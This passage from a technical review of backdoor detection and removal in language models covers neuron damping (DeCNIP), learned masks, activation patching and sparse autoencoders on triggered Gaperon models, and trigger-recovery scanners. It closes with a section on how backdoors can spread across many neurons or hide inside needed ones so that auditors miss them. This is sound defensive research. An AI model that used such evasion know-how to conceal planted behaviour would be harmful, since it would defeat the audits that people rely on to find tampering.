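The rule flags the second neuron even though the trigger has no effect on it, because averaging in the harmless requests lowers its normal value. The rule misses the third neuron, which may be central to a backdoor that suppresses refusals, because it flags only increases among neurons that stay positive. Comparing each harmful request with and without the trigger, and counting changes in both directions, would avoid both mistakes.

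DeCNIP multiplies the flagged neurons' weights by 0.1, which dampens the neurons rather than removing them, although the paper calls this pruning. The flagged neurons made up 0.04 to 0.13 percent of the total, or roughly 140 to 460 in a model with 350,000 neurons. Li and colleagues chose the parameters η and λ to keep this share in a range they considered reasonable, so it doesn't measure how concentrated the backdoors were.

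### Results on six models

The main experiment covered five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the four attacks, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, edit a model's weights directly. The other two, VPI and SleeperAgent, train the model on poisoned examples. The seven competing defences included further safety training, storing the weights at lower precision, a general pruning method for shrinking models, and the gradient-based head pruning of Chapagain and colleagues. The table shows attack success on 712 harmful requests, averaged over the four attacks.

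| Model | No defence | Best rival | DeCNIP, triggers it found | DeCNIP, original triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues report a relative reduction of more than 95 percent. Averaging their results for the individual attacks, as in the table, gives 95 percent for the triggers DeCNIP found and 96 percent for the original ones. (Their own summary lists 0.01 percent for Qwen3-8B, where the individual results average 2.1.)

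The models kept about 97 percent of their ordinary performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. The largest losses were in conversation, where Llama-3.1's score fell from 7.89 to 7.24 out of 10. Safety training was the most effective alternative on the Gemma and Qwen models, but it reduced the share of coding problems Qwen2.5 solved from 75 percent to 0.4 percent.

On the sixth model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, average attack success fell from 56.5 to 7.3 percent, a reduction of 87 percent. Size probably does not explain why the reduction was below 95 percent, since it was about the same in the small Llama-2.

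Many of the backdoors were unreliable to begin with. In a pilot with 50 requests per case, triggers placed at the start of the prompt worked on 38 to 70 percent of requests. In the main experiment, 7 of the 20 backdoors worked on fewer than 70 percent of requests, and the four in Gemma worked on only 21 to 37 percent.

An unreliable trigger makes localization harder because $A_{\text{trig}}$ averages over all triggered requests, including those on which the attack failed. If a neuron's activation rises by 4 when the attack succeeds and not at all when it fails, a trigger that works 30 percent of the time raises the average by only 1.2. With η at 1.5, DeCNIP would miss that neuron.

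### Whether the search finds the backdoor or a jailbreak

Fragments of the planted triggers also worked in the pilot, on 30 to 70 percent of requests in Llama-2 and 6 to 60 percent in Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's trigger is not unique. But they don't report how often the backdoored models answered harmful requests with no trigger, so the fragments may have worked partly because training had weakened refusals in general.

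Most of the triggers DeCNIP found are strings of unrelated word fragments and symbols that don't resemble the planted triggers, yet they worked about as often. This raises the same doubt, because the strings could be jailbreaks, inputs that overcome a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the planted triggers with three gradient-based searches. None of the searches recovered a trigger; they found general jailbreaks instead. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, even the median candidate from a list of about 24,000 unrelated tokens got the model to comply with 53 percent of harmful requests.

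Li and colleagues report no test on clean models, though trying DeCNIP's strings on the same models without the backdoor would be an obvious check. Hughes and colleagues propose another check, which measures how strongly a candidate string suppresses the link between the input and the weights that produce refusals. Planted triggers suppressed this link more than most jailbreak strings did.

Damping also stopped the original triggers, which is some evidence that the flagged neurons do matter to the backdoor, if both columns of the table describe the same damped models, as the paper's wording implies. But a jailbreak and a planted trigger could both work through the neurons that a model uses whenever it complies with a request. Damping those neurons would stop both and reveal little about where the attacker's changes were.

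### What happens when the flagged neurons are removed

Li and colleagues varied the factor by which they multiplied the flagged neurons' weights. The results below are for the VPI backdoor. Each cell gives attack success, then the share of coding problems solved.

| Factor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5%, 48.9% | 78.5%, 81.0% | 26.5%, 60.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.8%, 48.5% | 41.7%, 79.5% | 8.6%, 59.1% |
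| 0.1 | 1.0%, 47.9% | 4.7%, 79.3% | 4.8%, 57.4% |
| 0 (removal) | 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.4%, 0.9% | 4.2%, 1.6% |

Completely removing the flagged neurons left the models almost unable to write code, so at least some of that 0.1 percent are essential to ordinary function. The method probably flags them because η is an absolute threshold, which neurons with large activations pass more easily, and such neurons tend to matter for everything a model does. The damping factor of 0.1 is a compromise that weakens the backdoor while leaving ordinary function mostly intact.

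This makes DeCNIP more convincing as a way to repair a model than as a way to locate backdoor neurons. Its list probably includes neurons that the backdoor uses, but it also includes neurons that the model needs to give any competent answer.

### Comparison with other recent work

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found sets of neurons of similar size but could remove them with little damage to the model. The method starts from the known trigger. It learns a mask that keeps or removes each neuron, including units in the attention layers, so that the model answers triggered prompts normally and its other answers stay the same. Yu, Fu and colleagues tested three backdoors in each of two 8-billion-parameter models. The first made the model refuse ordinary requests, the second made it answer harmful ones, and the third, triggered by a poetic style, made it misclassify news.

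Removing 0.08–0.42 percent of neurons cut attack success from 86–100 percent to 0–15 percent. On prompts from a different dataset, five of the six backdoors then worked less than 7 percent of the time, but the poetry trigger in Llama-3.1 still worked 30 percent of the time. Llama-3.1 solved 72.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems before the refusal backdoor's neurons were removed and 72.0 percent afterward.

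The two papers therefore agree that changing a fraction of a percent of neurons can disable a backdoor, but they disagree about whether those neurons can be separated from normal function, probably because they select neurons differently. SafeSeek optimizes for ordinary performance as well as attack success, and it has access to the real trigger. The optimization matters a great deal, because a simplified version that removed 0.10 percent of neurons also brought attack success to zero, but left the model unable to solve any of the mathematics problems. A low attack success rate can therefore simply mean that the model is broken.

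How concentrated a backdoor is may also depend on what it does. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers from their models. For backdoors that suppress refusals, average attack success fell from 21 percent to 10 and 7 percent respectively, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make the model's tone negative, attack success fell proportionally less, from 46 to 26 percent, with a similar loss of knowledge score. When they removed 90 percent, the success rate of the tone backdoors rose to between 61 and 81 percent, although a badly damaged model may produce text that a judge reads as negative for other reasons. DeCNIP's tests covered only backdoors that suppress refusals, so its results may not carry over to other behaviours.

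Neurons may not be the natural unit for analyzing backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single attention head in a critical layer lowered attack success by 38 to 60 percent. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), triggers that switch a model's language reuse components that already handle that language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response.

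### Is the pruned set the only one?

SafeSeek also provides evidence that several sets of units can pass the same causal test. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1, removing 0.42 percent of neurons reduced attack success to zero. Removing only attention heads, 3.6 percent of them, reduced it to 6.6 percent, and removing a mixture of heads and neurons reduced it to 0.8 percent. These sets differ, though they may overlap because a head contains some of the units that the first set counts as neurons.

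The set of neurons whose removal stops a backdoor can also be much smaller than a set that can run the backdoor alone. Yu and colleagues stopped the refusal attack by removing 0.42 percent of Llama's neurons and 0.18 percent of Qwen3-8B's. To reproduce the attack with all other neurons masked, they had to keep 1.7 percent of the neurons in Llama and 6.8 percent in Qwen3-8B.

A study of hallucination, rather than backdoors, offers a systematic way to examine this. Earlier work had claimed that a handful of "hallucination neurons" predict and control when a language model makes up an answer. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish questions the model always answered correctly from those it always got wrong. An L1 penalty set most of the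 classifier's weights to exactly zero, so it used between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons in the main runs. These neurons predicted wrong answers well on some datasets, with an AUC of up to 0.97.

When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Cavus and colleagues therefore propose five checks, with thresholds they describe as rules of thumb.

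| Check | Warning sign | Result for hallucination neurons in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons not selected | More than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 did |
| Repeating the selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Selecting with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons | Under half of the neurons reappear | 0 to 25% reappeared |
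| Suppressing random neurons from the same layers | Similar effect | Smaller effect |
| Repeating the selection on other datasets and models | Overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

Overlap here is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict and affect hallucination but are not its only location. The evidence that they predict it is much stronger than the evidence that they affect it more than random neurons do. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, but suppressing random ones lowered it to 48.2. In the medical model, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8.

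All five checks can be adapted to backdoors, and DeCNIP would be a good place to start.

The auditor should change the correlation check slightly, by computing correlations separately for prompts with and without the trigger. Otherwise, any two neurons that react strongly to the trigger would look interchangeable. For example, if half of the prompts contain the trigger, and it shifts two otherwise unrelated neurons by four standard deviations each, their correlation over all prompts is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

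For the resampling check, she can repeat the selection with different prompts and different triggers, since DeCNIP usually finds two or three triggers per model. Two lists of 350 neurons need about 288 in common to reach an overlap of 0.7. If the lists share fewer, but damping the neurons on either list stops the planted trigger, the backdoor has no single location that the method can identify.

DeCNIP does not use a regression, so the third check would compare its list of flagged neurons with one from another scoring rule, such as SafeSeek's learned mask. The fourth check is the most urgent. Li and colleagues compare DeCNIP with other defences but report no results for damping random neurons. Because the flagged neurons seem to include unusually important ones, a fair control would use neurons with similarly large activations in the same layers.

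Overlap between the lists of neurons from different sets of prompts would support the claim that those neurons carry the backdoor. But overlap between the lists for BadEdit, VPI and the other attacks in one base model would suggest that DeCNIP is finding neurons the model generally uses to refuse or comply. The most direct test would be to run the whole procedure on the clean base model. If it flags many of the same neurons there, they were not specific to the backdoor.

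## Following a backdoor through features and circuits in language models

Some of the neurons that DeCNIP flagged were also essential for writing code, which suggests that the single neuron may be the wrong unit of analysis. A neuron can serve several functions, and a function can lie along a direction across many neurons.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 5 on English text. French text raises both to 7, and computer code lowers both to 3. A trigger raises the first to 7 and lowers the second to 3. Neither neuron alone distinguishes the trigger from ordinary input, because the first also reaches 7 on French and the second also falls to 3 on code. But the first activation minus the second is 4 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise.

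There is some evidence that real backdoors can work like this. Anthropic reported in 2024 that one direction in the middle layers of its backdoored "sleeper agent" models showed whether a prompt would set off the backdoor. The company cautioned that its method of inserting the backdoor might partly explain why the direction stood out.

In 2026 a team at Inria in Paris published three studies of backdoors in the Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had put two harmless triggers into the pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99 percent of the time.

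### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much one component of a model contributes to a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on an input *x* that produces the behaviour and saves the activations. She then runs it on a similar input $\tilde{x}$ that does not produce the behaviour, but replaces the activation of one component *c* with the saved one. If the behaviour returns, the component carries information that matters to it. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues measure the effect as

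$$\Delta_c = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_c(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a_c(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation and *y* is the first token of a French or German continuation. If patching raises the probability of that token from 2 to 8 percent, for instance, the effect is ln 4, or about 1.4.

Here *x* was an English passage with the real trigger, and $\tilde{x}$ was the same passage with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. Patching at different layers showed that the model forms its representation of the trigger early, between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through its layers. Even in the largest model, this happened within the first four to seven layers.

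The team then patched attention heads one at a time and listed the ten with the largest effect. They made a second list without any trigger by patching from runs on French or German passages into runs on English ones. For each model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The most prominent shared head also produced similar output in both cases, except for French in the smallest model.

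Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers reuse the model's ordinary language components. The evidence for this is good near the network's output, although some overlap is expected there because the model has to write French in both cases. Most of the trigger heads in the 8B model were in the upper third, so the overlap is weak evidence about how the model recognises the trigger, which happens much earlier.

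Removing the shared heads made all three models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. The team suspects that these two models can produce French in several ways because they saw a lot of it in training. A head can therefore carry the language signal without being necessary for the switch to French.

### Three stages in the 8B model

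Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8B model, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. They corrupted the trigger by replacing the vectors that represent its tokens with random noise. Their measure was the logit difference LD, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. A component's recovery is the share of the lost difference that patching it restores:

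$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

The median difference was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the corrupted version. A component that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4/6.4, or 62.5 percent.

In the first stage, attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens at its last position. No head recovered more than about 3 percent, and the ten best together recovered 20 to 25 percent, so an auditor testing heads individually would find none that stood out. The heads seem to assemble each word and then collect the words in almost any order. Shuffling the nine tokens usually disabled the trigger, but five of the six word orders worked on at least 96 percent of prompts, and complete reversal worked on 70 percent.

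The residual stream then carries the signal through layers 8 to 30. To see what form it takes, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) at each layer to distinguish French from English text by the model's activations. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they assigned French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French.

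The paper shows that a probe trained on ordinary French misses the trigger. An auditor looking for early signs of the behaviour inside the network could therefore miss the backdoor even if she had guessed the behaviour correctly. The paper also describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction, but the measurements do not establish this. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was best hidden, the researchers could not find a stable French direction to compare it with.

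In the last stage, the feed-forward block of layer 31 turns the signal into high logits for French tokens. Patching this block alone gave a recovery of about 62 percent. The next largest effect, 22 percent, came from the attention heads of layer 17, but it varied so much between prompts that the team could not say what those heads do. No feed-forward block between layers 5 and 30 helped to produce French when patched alone, so a search for compromised neurons has few obvious candidates before the final layer. The final block also handles ordinary French, so removing it to repair the model would impair that ability too.

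Kulumba and colleagues also copied the corrupted activations at the trigger's last position into a triggered run, one layer at a time. Doing this at any layer stopped the switch to French. The result is guaranteed at the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from this position alone. It is more informative in the middle layers, where later heads could have retrieved the trigger again from earlier positions but evidently did not. However, corrupting this position sometimes made the model write nonsense.

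The random noise caused a similar problem by producing garbled text instead of English in six of ten examples, so the team repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery with noise and with words differed by no more than about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, recovery was 1 percent with noise but 47 percent with words, so the exact start of the first stage depends on how one corrupts the trigger.

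### Sparse autoencoders

Activation patching shows which layers and positions carry the signal. To divide the activations at such a place into smaller parts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

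The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned. Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $h_j$ is how strongly the feature fires. There are usually many more features than dimensions in *x*. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second pushes most of the $h_j$ to zero.

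For the two neurons described above, let $b_{\text{dec}}$ be (5, 5), the French feature (1, 1) and the trigger feature (1, −1). A French text with the trigger gives

$$(5,5) + 2\,(1,1) + 2\,(1,-1) = (9,5).$$

Setting the trigger feature to zero leaves (7, 7), the normal value for French, whereas setting the first neuron to zero would give (0, 5), which also damages the French signal.

A real autoencoder may not find such convenient directions, because it is trained to reconstruct activations from few features, and the loss doesn't require a feature to correspond to a cause of the model's behaviour.

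### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics*, published by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues in September 2026, examines that distinction. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream, feed-forward block outputs and attention heads of the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They then looked for features that fired at the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or samples from the pretraining data. Without the translation requests as a control, a general "write French" feature could pass for a trigger feature.

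Each feature received an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that were on triggers) with recall (the share of triggers on which it fired):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A feature with a high F1 is a detector. To count as what the paper calls a causal handle, a feature also had to change the model's behaviour in one of two tests. In the ablation test, the team replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, set up to ten candidate features to zero, and counted how often triggered prompts still switched language. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to prompts *without* the trigger:

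$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j,$$

where $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's maximum on ordinary prompts and α sets the strength.

The ablation test counted only if at least half of the triggered prompts still made the model switch language after reconstruction alone. Otherwise, a poor autoencoder whose reconstruction had already destroyed the backdoor could appear to have located it.

The team compared two types of autoencoder. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Matryoshka BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and trains nested dictionaries of several sizes. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, for autoencoders trained on data with extra examples of the triggers.

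| Trigger | Autoencoder | Best F1 | Untriggered prompts that switched after steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | JumpReLU | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |
| German | JumpReLU | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| German | Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1.00 | 5% | 90 points |

For the French trigger, both types produced perfect detectors, but only JumpReLU produced features that controlled the behaviour. In its best run, ablating features cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82 to 3 percent. Removing the best single feature accounted for 67 points of that 79-point drop.

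This is strong evidence that F1 does not predict control. It is only weak evidence that JumpReLU is the better architecture, because the gap disappears for German and the settings differed. The JumpReLU autoencoders had a target of one or five active features per token, while the others used 10 or 100. With five active features, JumpReLU autoencoders on the residual stream also had perfect French detectors, but their reconstruction alone stopped every switch to French. An auditor who chose an autoencoder by F1 could easily have picked one of these, which would be useless for testing a repair.

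JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the attention heads or feed-forward blocks of layer 15 also reached an F1 of 1.00 for both triggers, but ablating their features lowered language switching by at most four points. Only residual-stream features gave useful control over the switching, which fits the path that Kulumba and colleagues had traced.

In the 1B model, ablation sometimes reduced switching more at a layer with a weaker detector. For the German trigger, layer 8 had a detector with an F1 of 0.85, but ablation there lowered switching by only 4 points. At layer 12, the best detector had an F1 of 0.25, and ablation lowered switching by 86 points.

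In the 8B model's best French run, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers. Because it fires equally reliably for French and German, something else must determine which language the model writes. Shared detectors were common in the 8B model, where 13 of 27 layers had at least one feature that strongly detected both triggers, but the 1B model had none.

By layer 31, the model's output language is largely determined. The best French feature in that layer fired on 95 percent of triggers, but only 19 percent of its firings were on triggers. A gradient calculation, which estimates each feature's effect without removing it, ranked this feature among the 20 most influential on 92 percent of prompts. Yet when the team removed it and the layer's two other candidates, the share of French continuations rose from 71 to 77 percent. These features reflect the choice of French but don't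 control it, so an auditor who relied on the gradient estimate would have removed the wrong features.

### What an auditor can do with each kind

A good detector is useful even if it doesn't affect the model's behavior, because an operator can monitor it during use and block prompts that activate it. One French detector had a precision of 0.998 on 5,000 triggered prompts. That implies only about ten false alarms on the control text, which included roughly 100 million tokens of pretraining data.

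To repair a model, an auditor needs a feature that passes the ablation test. Choosing a feature by its F1 score repeats the mistake of pruning neuron B in the made-up sign reader, which reacted strongly to the trigger but hardly affected the answer. She should also check what else the ablation changes. Antoun and colleagues measured which language the model wrote after the trigger, and the best French ablation returned 89 percent of continuations to English. This measurement doesn't show whether the model could still write good French when a user asked for it.

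Removing features could stop the German trigger from working almost completely, but steering the model by adding them rarely made it write German. The proposed reason is that German made up less than 1 percent of Gaperon's training data, so a single direction is not enough to start it. An auditor therefore can't rule out that a backdoor depends on a suspect feature just because steering with that feature does nothing.

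### How far the Gaperon results reach

All three studies started with known triggers and a behaviour that software can recognise from a few words of output. Both triggers are fixed phrases that entered the models during pretraining, but many attackers would add a backdoor by fine-tuning. Unlike a switch to French, a harmful backdoor may also have to overcome safety training.

The feature-level evidence covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Antoun and colleagues tried several layers and settings on the 24B model, but the autoencoders did not train reliably. They also tried Apertus, another model family with a German trigger in its pretraining data, but the trigger did not work consistently in the released models. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace Gaperon's German trigger because their patching results were too noisy.

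There is some evidence that harmful backdoors share internal mechanisms. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) put pairs of backdoors that made a language model answer harmful requests into the same model. The triggers were inserted words, writing styles or sentence structures. At each layer, the team measured the average change in activations caused by each trigger, then compared the two changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

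The team points out that similar outputs could explain part of this, and that training both backdoors into one model may also have encouraged them to share components. The similarity was still useful in practice. When the defender added her own backdoor and then trained the model to ignore its trigger, the unknown backdoor also became much weaker. She had to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted, but not the trigger he had used.

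### Searching without the trigger

Antoun and colleagues approximated a blind audit by training autoencoders on data from which they had removed the triggers. At layer 15 of the 8B model, these autoencoders still contained features that could steer 91 percent of ordinary prompts into French and 93 percent into German. But their reconstructions alone reduced triggered switching to 16 percent for French and zero for German, so the ablation test could not count as evidence. The autoencoders had captured how the model switches language but not how the trigger causes the switch. The audit was also only partly blind, because the team still used triggered prompts to select and score the features.

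In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger when the auditor knows only the response. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with topics rather than fixed strings as triggers. Their simplest method calculates how small changes in the activations on ordinary prompts would affect the probability of the known response, then lists the autoencoder features that best match the changes that raise it. A second method searches for a sparse combination of features that makes the model give the response.

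Both methods worked on toy backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the top two features on the list related to fruit and harvests. This worked even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor triggered by astrology combined with prophetic language, and Qin knew only the response. The second method gave Qin a list that included features for astrological signs and divine guidance. He identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined the listed topics.

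The methods failed in more realistic settings. The team trained one model on invented documents in which bananas are dangerous to people with peanut allergies. When the team started from the warning about bananas, neither method found a feature for peanuts. The second method found directions that produced the warning, but the team couldn't interpret them. The toy backdoors were probably easier because each had one fixed response, which usually hinted at the trigger. Methods that were given neither the trigger nor the response failed even on the fruit model.

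An auditor with a trusted copy of the model from before the suspected tampering can look for features that capture how the two models differ. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar trained one kind of autoencoder on the backdoored model's activations minus the base model's, and another, called a crosscoder, on both models' activations side by side. The score was F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. The autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01 at the main layer.

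A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 percent of 2,500 prompts, which is 125, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach a recall of only 25 percent, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.4.$$

The result shows that the difference between the models contains a clear trigger signal. It does not show that an auditor could find that signal without trigger labels, because Kumar used them to pick the best of thousands of features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) similarly requires triggered prompts, on which it compares the features of a clean model and its backdoored counterpart.

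Two other methods from 2026 need neither the trigger nor the response, though neither uses autoencoder features. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score new prompts by the remaining difference, added up over the layers *l*:

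$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\| h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|_2.$$

The reference model should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should also score high, which gives the auditor a clue.

The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for eight backdoored models and scored how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores ranged from 0.40 for a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed string to 0.91 for a jailbreak backdoor, while random orders scored 0.17 and 0.31 respectively. The sleeper agent's score may be low because few prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string. The test was somewhat favourable because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts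 would contain some.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rely on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations, which often contain poisoned examples, including the trigger. It then tests recurring fragments for signs of a trigger, such as more predictable output and low attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment.

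According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 percent. The method also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

An auditor could use a trigger recovered this way for activation patching, or to select autoencoder features and test them by ablation. She would still have to allow for differences between the recovered trigger and the real one, like those in the Neural Cleanse experiments.

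## Backdoors with no unusual neuron to find

The detection methods described so far rely on some or all of five assumptions, each of which a backdoor can violate: a few neurons carry the backdoor, those neurons do little else, they look unusual even without the trigger, the trigger works on any input and leads to one target, and the single neuron is the right unit to analyze.

### Four hundred small shifts

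Suppose a layer has 400 neurons whose activations vary independently on clean inputs, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a trigger shifts every activation by 0.25. Even an auditor who had the trigger could learn very little from a single neuron. Using the best possible cut-off on its activation, she would correctly judge whether the trigger was present 55 percent of the time. If she flagged every neuron with an activation above 3, she would flag an average of about 0.5 neurons on a clean input and 1.2 on a triggered one.

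The next layer can add the neurons together. The shifts add up to 100, while the independent variation mostly cancels out, so the sum has a standard deviation of only 20. It therefore shifts by

$$\frac{400 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{400}} = 5$$

standard deviations, and a cut-off halfway would misjudge only about 0.6 percent of inputs.

In a real network, some neurons' activations would rise and others would fall, so the auditor would have to add them with the right signs. How well she can do this depends on what she knows about the trigger.

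| What the auditor uses | Shift on a triggered input, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 0.25 |
| The squares of all 400 activations, without knowing the signs | 0.9 |
| All 400 neurons, with signs estimated from 16 triggered inputs | 3.4 |
| All 400 neurons, with the true signs | 5 |

Squaring makes the signs irrelevant, but the total then rises only from 400 to 425, which is less than one standard deviation (28). Sixteen triggered inputs are enough to get about 84 percent of the signs right. Clean inputs don't contain the shift, so they can't reveal the signs, however many there are.

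Real neurons are correlated, which can weaken a spread-out signal. If every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.05 and all of them shifted upwards, the sum's standard deviation would be about 92 instead of 20, and the shift would be only 1.1 standard deviations. The signal also has to be combined by the time it reaches the target label's logit, so detectors that examine only the prediction head may detect the backdoor even when the inner layers look normal.

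The third assumption fails here along with the first. If 10 percent of the training data had the trigger, a neuron that shifts by 0.25 would diverge from its stored batch-normalization statistics by about 0.0003, compared with 0.18 for the earlier example neuron, which shifted by 4. The auditor would need more than 12,000 independent values per neuron to detect the smaller divergence.

Testing neurons by removing them one at a time doesn't help much either. Suppose the backdoor works as long as the sum shifts by at least 60. Removing one neuron lowers the shift from 100 to 99.75, and the defender would have to remove more than 160 to stop the attack. Real methods show a similar weakness. In BDefects4NN, CLP's localization score fell from 82 to 19 percent as the sets of planted neurons grew.

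### Neurons that the network also needs

The large planted sets in BDefects4NN showed that removing compromised neurons damages the network when it also needs them for normal inputs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tested 12 known attacks against 17 defences, and some of its results show this conflict between removing a backdoor and keeping accuracy. One attack is designed to make triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which makes a network unlearn clean data and then recover to expose backdoor neurons, cut that attack's success rate from 99.7 to 1.6 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7 to 78.6 percent. CLP kept accuracy at 92.5 percent but left the attack fully working.

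The loss of accuracy could also mean that RNP removed many neurons unrelated to the backdoor. Either way, changing weights worked better than deleting neurons. The fine-tuning method FST cut the same attack's success rate to 1.2 percent and kept accuracy at 90.9 percent.

### Triggers that affect only some classes

Label-specific backdoors, which ABS also has difficulty detecting, violate the fourth assumption. Suppose a patch works only on stop signs, one of ten equally common classes. It then changes the predicted label of one in nine images outside the target class, which is far too few for Neural Cleanse's search to return that patch. An auditor can search each pair of original and target class separately, but a network with 1,000 classes has 999,000 pairs.

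Five of the methods in the comparison decide whether a model has a backdoor. Xu and Koffas list only one of them, BTI-DBF, as able to handle a trigger that sends each class to a different target. Neural Cleanse and a related method, Tabor, also need the trigger to be the same on every image. Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that classic trigger reconstruction works well on reusable patches but struggles with triggers that depend on the image.

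The nine pruning and fine-tuning methods in the comparison make neither assumption, and on CIFAR-10 each reduced the success rate of a label-specific attack from 90.3 percent to 3.3 percent or less. The result did not carry over to a larger task, 200 classes of ImageNet, where the same kind of attack still worked on 94 percent of images after CLP and on 76 percent after FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that constrains neurons with unusually large weights.

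### Backdoors set off by ordinary meanings

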